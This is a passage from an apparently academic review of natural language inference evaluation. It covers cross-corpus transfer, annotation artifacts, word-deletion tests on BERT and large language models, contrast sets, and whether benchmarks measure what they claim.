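They mostly use Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that rank in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share that rank in opposite orders. They count values above 0.8 as high. With 20 methods there are 190 pairs, so a τ of 0.8 means that 171 pairs rank in the same order and 19 in opposite orders.

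Liu, Lee and colleagues compared 20 methods on 32 question-answering benchmarks. The six benchmarks with questions written by people usually ranked the methods similarly, with a τ of 0.87 between SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. The lowest τ they list among the six is 0.69. Cutting SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 examples to 20,000 barely changed the ranking, with a τ of 0.94 against the full version. bAbI, a set of artificial tasks about a simulated world, ranked the methods quite differently from the other benchmarks. A method can generalise across benchmarks without producing models that do, since a model trained only on SQuAD does badly on other benchmarks.

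The same contrast appears in the NLI study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. Their six models rank in the same order on SNLI and MultiNLI when trained and tested on the same corpus, apart from one tie on SNLI, so concurrence is almost perfect. But their target gaps from SNLI to MultiNLI were at least 8.5 points. Someone could therefore have used either corpus to choose a design, but could not have relied on a finished model's in-domain score when choosing which model to use.

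Concurrence between tests can be low. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, compared six methods on 18 train-test splits of four datasets, all testing compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. The average concurrence was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed the paper's threshold of 0.7. Random variation explains only some of this disagreement, because the same test repeated with different seeds had an average concurrence of 0.76. Tests made from human-written data agreed better with each other, at 0.54. Whether two tests used the same source data mattered more than whether they defined compositional generalisation in the same way.

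Researchers who develop a training method on one NLI corpus should therefore check how it ranks on others, especially if some are artificial. Good concurrence would justify using a single corpus to compare methods, but not using its score to predict performance on other text.

### One score or the whole table

A single score helps someone who has to pick one model weigh each model's strengths against its weaknesses, and an agreed formula stops laboratories from choosing the columns that favour their own models. An average also allows a rough comparison with people. Yang and colleagues had human annotators label samples of GLUE-X's outside data. The annotators averaged 81.3% and the best model 74.6%, whereas more than 20 models had beaten the human baseline on the original GLUE leaderboard.

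But readers can't recover the individual scores from an average, while they can easily calculate an average from the full table. Seven more numbers take little space. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, since any one of them can hide a trade-off. The strongest practical argument for a single score is that it prevents selective reporting. It does so only if researchers fix the formula and the list of tests before they see the results, and they can do that and still report the individual scores.

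The best practice is therefore to publish every cell and add a summary chosen in advance for a stated purpose. A mean, preferably weighted by how common each kind of text will be, suits a user who knows what mixture of text to expect. The lowest score suits a user who cannot predict the mixture and for whom a failure would be serious. Ranks and wins suit comparisons where points on different tests are not equivalent, as long as the reader can also see the size of each difference.

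With the whole table, readers can also answer questions the researchers did not ask. Suppose a user expects some sentence pairs like those in SciTail and the rest like those in PAWS. OPT 30B is 16.1 points better on SciTail, and OLMo 2 32B is 19.9 points better on PAWS, so OPT is the better choice only if more than 55% of the pairs resemble SciTail. Readers could not calculate this threshold from the averages of 63.9% and 70.2% alone.

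## What good or bad transfer shows about inference

A researcher who treats a low transfer score as proof that a model cannot infer is making an argument with two premises:

1. A model that grasps inference would do well on any sound corpus for the task.
2. This model does badly on a sound corpus for the task.

The conclusion is that the model does not grasp inference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis started their 2019 study from something close to the first premise. They expected a model that had learned to identify inferential relationships in one dataset to identify them in another designed for the same task. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each is doubtful as stated.

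### Why a competent model might still do badly

The first premise is too strong because inference requires knowledge as well as reasoning. Lappin describes a 2024 test on sentence pairs from computer science journals, in which experts had an estimated F1 score of 89.3 and non-experts 79.8. The non-experts can infer, but they probably knew less computer science. A model that does badly on SciTail may likewise lack knowledge of school science.

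The argument is sound only if both corpora apply the labels in the same way. SNLI and SICK do not, so a model's failure on SICK is weak evidence for the conclusion. The older models' accuracy losses between SNLI and MultiNLI are much better evidence, since the instructions for those two corpora were nearly identical.

The second premise can fail because a low score sometimes reflects a bias toward one label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, prompted Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B with ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The model scored 67.2% and gave 63% of the pairs the same label. Their published figures imply that correcting for this bias would raise its accuracy to about 82%, although the correction adds nothing to what the model has learned.

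A model that transfers poorly can still have learned part of the task. The LSTM that Bowman and colleagues trained on SNLI did worse on SICK than always giving the same answer would have, but its SNLI training helped a lot once it was also trained on SICK's labeled examples.

A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. Bad transfer is some evidence that a model can't infer, and the evidence is stronger when a model that can infer would rarely do badly on the test corpus.

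### When a shortcut transfers

Good transfer doesn't prove that a model understands inference, even if any model that does would transfer well. A model without that understanding might do well on both corpora for another reason, most obviously a shortcut that works on both.

Shortcuts are most likely to transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both, one for each label, and tended to use the same wording patterns. A model that has learned from SNLI that "nobody" signals contradiction can therefore use the same rule on MultiNLI.

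Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to have learned inference or shortcuts, and that a model that has learned inference transfers well 80% of the time.

| | Corpora share artifacts | Corpora do not |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance that a shortcut model transfers well | 50% | 10% |
| Probability that the model infers, after good transfer | 62% | 89% |
| Probability that the model infers, after bad transfer | 29% | 18% |

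Good transfer between corpora that share artifacts barely moves the probability from 50%. The same result on an unrelated corpus is strong evidence.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on other corpora to measure how well the artifacts transfer. These corpora included JOCI, which pairs SNLI premises with hypotheses that a program generated from world knowledge. They report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a pair with a given label above a pair without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

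They also trained DIIN, which reads both sentences, with and without weighting the training pairs to make the artifacts less useful. The table uses the mildest of their weightings.

| Training → test | Hypothesis-only AUC | DIIN, ordinary training | DIIN, weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MultiNLI, matched | 0.63 | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| MultiNLI → SNLI | 0.65 | 68.5% | 64.2% |
| SNLI → SICK | 0.63 | 52.1% | 53.5% |
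| MultiNLI → SICK | 0.61 | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| SNLI → JOCI | 0.51 | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| MultiNLI → JOCI | 0.46 | 41.2% | 48.8% |

The artifacts a model learns from either SNLI or MultiNLI help it on the other but are useless or misleading on JOCI. Weighted training lowered DIIN's accuracy by about 4 points in transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI but raised it on SICK and JOCI. If the weighting had just made DIIN a worse model, its accuracy should have fallen on SICK and JOCI too. More likely, some of its transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI came from artifacts the two datasets share.

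The SICK result is surprising because nobody wrote SICK's hypotheses to fit a label, and a hypothesis-only model trained on SICK did no better than the majority class. One possible link is negation, which often marks contradictions in both SICK and SNLI. AUC can also detect a weak signal that accuracy misses when one label dominates.

A model that relies on a shortcut can even appear to transfer very well. The hypothesis-only classifiers that Proebsting and Poliak trained cannot infer, since they never see a premise. But their hypothesis-only BERT had a target gap of only 7 points when trained on GPT-4's hypotheses and tested on SNLI's, and 8 points in the other direction. Both gaps are smaller than the 10 points for an ordinary BERT model trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI. A small target gap is therefore not enough to establish competence when the writers of both corpora followed the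 same instructions.

### Sentences with the nouns taken out

Another way to look for shortcuts is to damage the text so badly that inference should become impossible, then check whether accuracy falls. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, deleting whole classes of words from the training pairs, the test pairs or both. BERT scored 83.7% with nothing removed.

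| Words removed | From training only | From test only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 80.7% | 69.8% | 73.4% |
| Verbs | 81.4% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 71.1% | 52.9% | 61.3% |

BERT lost only 3 points when it trained on 393,000 pairs without nouns. This result is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the one in the middle column, because the test pairs were intact and BERT had learned about nouns in pretraining. In the middle column, BERT kept 72% of its advantage over guessing on test pairs that a person would often find unreadable.

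Some of that accuracy may not come from artifacts. In one pair that BERT labelled correctly, removing the nouns left the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". A reader who assumes that the missing nouns match can also see the contradiction. Other correct answers are harder to justify from the remaining words, such as "contradiction" for the pair "The intends that with appropriate in developing this" and "The discourages to consult with any".

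Talman and colleagues treated the deletions as a test of the dataset more than of the model. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on ANLI's first round fell from 73.8% to 43.7% without nouns, which left about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. They concluded that ANLI was the better corpus because fewer clues remained after the deletions.

A year later, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, extended the deletions to eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-base. Results varied widely. Removing nouns from the test data lowered accuracy on judging the sentiment of film reviews only from 94.6% to 87.3%, which is unsurprising because words like "awful" remain, but lowered accuracy on RTE from 70.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. They also tested whether RoBERTa could guess the missing words. In a corpus of paraphrases, it guessed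 a missing noun correctly 34% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact and 15% when the other nouns were missing too, so a model may recover a little of the deleted text.

In 2022, RoBERTa scored 47.3% on RTE after training without nouns. This equals the share of entailments in the test data, so the model had probably predicted the same label for every example. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment in 2026 with three seeds, the average rose to 62.9%.

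### The same deletions with large language models

The 2026 study ran eight large language models on the damaged pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy survived:

share kept = 100 × (accuracy on damaged pairs − chance) / (accuracy on intact pairs − chance)

Damaged input also pushes language models towards a single answer. Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 96% of MultiNLI pairs without nouns. Centred accuracy corrects for this by subtracting each label's average score over all the pairs before picking the highest. Suppose that "neutral" averages 0.7 on the damaged pairs, "entailment" 0.2 and "contradiction" 0.1. A pair that scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would ordinarily be labelled "neutral". After the subtraction its scores are −0.2, 0.2 and 0, so it is labelled "entailment". The method does not use the correct labels, and it suits MultiNLI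 and ANLI because their labels are roughly balanced.

The correction changes the results a great deal for some models. On MultiNLI without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy by raw scores and 49% by centred scores. The table gives the share kept. RoBERTa, Mistral and Grok have only raw scores.

| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, no verbs | ANLI, no verbs |
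|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% | 81% | 66% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 79% | 49% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 76% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 71% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 64% | 58% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 66% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 50% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43% | 38% | 60% | 68% |

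With the nouns removed, every model that answered directly kept more of its accuracy on MultiNLI than on ANLI, usually at least twice as much. Grok, which reasons before it answers, was the exception, but its scores come from only 400 pairs per task.

The gap between the two corpora is much smaller when the verbs are deleted instead of the nouns, so part of the noun result may reflect ANLI's subject matter. By the 2021 study's counts, the premises in ANLI's first round have nearly four nouns per verb, compared with about 1.5 in MultiNLI. Deleting the nouns from an encyclopaedia passage removes most of its facts, so accuracy should fall further on ANLI even if the two corpora had equally many artifacts.

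Memorisation was the main rival explanation for the language models' robustness on MultiNLI, which is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for runs of 13 tokens from the test pairs. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 21% of MultiNLI's, yet the models were more robust on MultiNLI. Pairs whose premise appeared in the training data also lost about as much accuracy as the others.

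Their best evidence comes from 368 new pairs based on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid known clues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes negations such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the other pairs. Because the pairs are new, memorisation cannot explain either result.

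These experiments do not establish that the models cannot draw inferences. Lappin takes the 2021 results as a sign that BERT relied mainly on surface patterns, which is a reasonable reading for BERT. But the eight language models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact new pairs, which lacked the usual clues. The pairs were easy, and most had a label from only one volunteer. A hypothesis-only classifier still got 42% of them right, so some clues remained, but far too few to explain scores above 90%. A model can evidently exploit clues in broken text and still draw inferences from intact text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding", which they regard as a matter of degree.

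### Small edits and changes of genre

Deleting nouns produces text that nobody would write. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a less disruptive test in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. An expert takes an existing test example and makes small edits that usually change the correct answer. The edited example keeps most of the original's artifacts, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer and get the new example wrong.

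In one of the ten datasets, the task is to decide whether a statement supports a claim. In one example, the statement is that school uniforms emphasise social divisions, and the claim is that uniforms should be worn at school. Changing "worn" to "banned" changes the answer from "against" to "for".

Gardner and colleagues score models by consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right. Consistency is stricter than accuracy simply because one error fails the whole set. A model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would pass only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of four-example sets. It is therefore fairer to compare accuracy on the original examples with accuracy on the edited ones, which was also much lower for several datasets.

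Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on nearly all the datasets. Its consistency was still far below its accuracy on the original examples, and prompting it to write out its reasoning did not raise consistency on any dataset. None of these contrast sets is for NLI, but the SNLI pairs that Srikanth and Rudinger edited are similar to a contrast set, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell on those too.

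A failure on a contrast set or challenge set is easier to interpret than a failure under a change of genre. A new genre brings new words, new facts and perhaps harder sentences, any of which could lower accuracy. Shortcuts may also keep working in the new genre, as they did for hypothesis-only models in MultiNLI's unfamiliar genres, so steady accuracy does not rule them out. HANS uses simple words and short sentences, so unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain a failure there, and reliance on words shared by the premise and hypothesis is a good explanation.

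A challenge set tests for a specific problem precisely, but it reveals little about how often that problem will arise in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues cite Arora and others (2021), who found that challenge sets involve a kind of change that neither new genres nor new classes fully capture. They recommend that researchers state which kind of change they are testing.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because no expert can write every possible edit. The same limit applies to ordinary test sets and whole corpora.

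### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and measurement theory offers two checks. A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure several abilities with the same set of methods. If two tests of different abilities agree closely because both are multiple-choice, the scores partly reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

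On this view, agreement between SNLI and MultiNLI is weak convergent evidence, because the two corpora share a method as well as testing the same ability, so the agreement could come from either. Agreement between SNLI and RTE would be more convincing. For discriminant evidence, a researcher would also want model rankings on NLI corpora to resemble one another more than they resemble the ranking on a corpus for a different task with the same answer format, such as sentiment classification.

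In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They ranked the models on every benchmark and calculated how well each pair of rankings agreed. They excluded eight benchmarks because these barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings.

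Reasoning benchmarks agreed well with one another, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks, so they distinguished poorly between reasoning and knowledge. Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias and refusal often disagreed even with others for the same concept. In one comparison, the model rankings from a benchmark's gender questions were closer to those from its race questions than to those from another benchmark's gender questions.

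Desai and colleagues then compared the effects of concept and format on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a concept or a format predicted more similar rankings, but format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model graded the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

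Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

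These results are a reason for caution about NLI, but they do not measure it, since inference was not one of the concepts studied. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. If strong models do better at everything, scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks will rise together even if the two abilities are distinct. Still, the rankings that Sun and colleagues compared also depended more on how researchers had built the tests than on what the tests were meant to measure.

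### Judging the model, ranking models or using one

Researchers draw different conclusions from the same transfer scores partly because they want to know different things. In 2019 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked what models had learned, and concluded that most could not generalise well in NLI. For the networks they tested, this conclusion is reasonably well supported between SNLI and MultiNLI but less so on SICK, where they conceded that different definitions of inference could partly explain the results. It should not be extended to later models without new tests, since the largest T5 had a target gap of only 2 points from MultiNLI to SNLI. In their 2026 paper, they are much more cautious about inferring understanding, or the lack of it, from a score.

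Zhang and colleagues made a more modest claim in 2020, that testing across datasets is "a more reliable benchmark" than testing within one. They argued that corpora with different sources and methods are less likely to share the same biases. Their claim requires only that transfer scores be less inflated than in-domain scores, which is almost certainly true for models trained on SNLI. Only two of the 14 test sets, the two sections of MultiNLI, came from SNLI's writing procedure. Zhang and colleagues also hoped that the average score would reflect real-world performance, which is harder to accept because several of the test sets were converted automatically from data for other tasks.

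Someone who only wants to use a model may care about neither claim. Gupta and colleagues point out that many applications do not need a general-purpose model, and that fine-tuning a medium-sized one still works better for a specific task. On this view, a model only has to work on the data it will be used on. A company that sorts photo captions need not worry about how its model performs on SICK, or about whether the model relies on a shortcut, as long as the shortcut keeps working.

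This holds only if the user knows what data is coming, and a held-out test can miss simple cases that will certainly turn up. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models to recognise duplicate questions, and all scored above 89% on the standard test. The researchers then tested the models on 53 sets of simple checks of skills such as handling negation and synonyms. No model reached 95% accuracy on even half of the sets, and on seven of them no model got above 60%.
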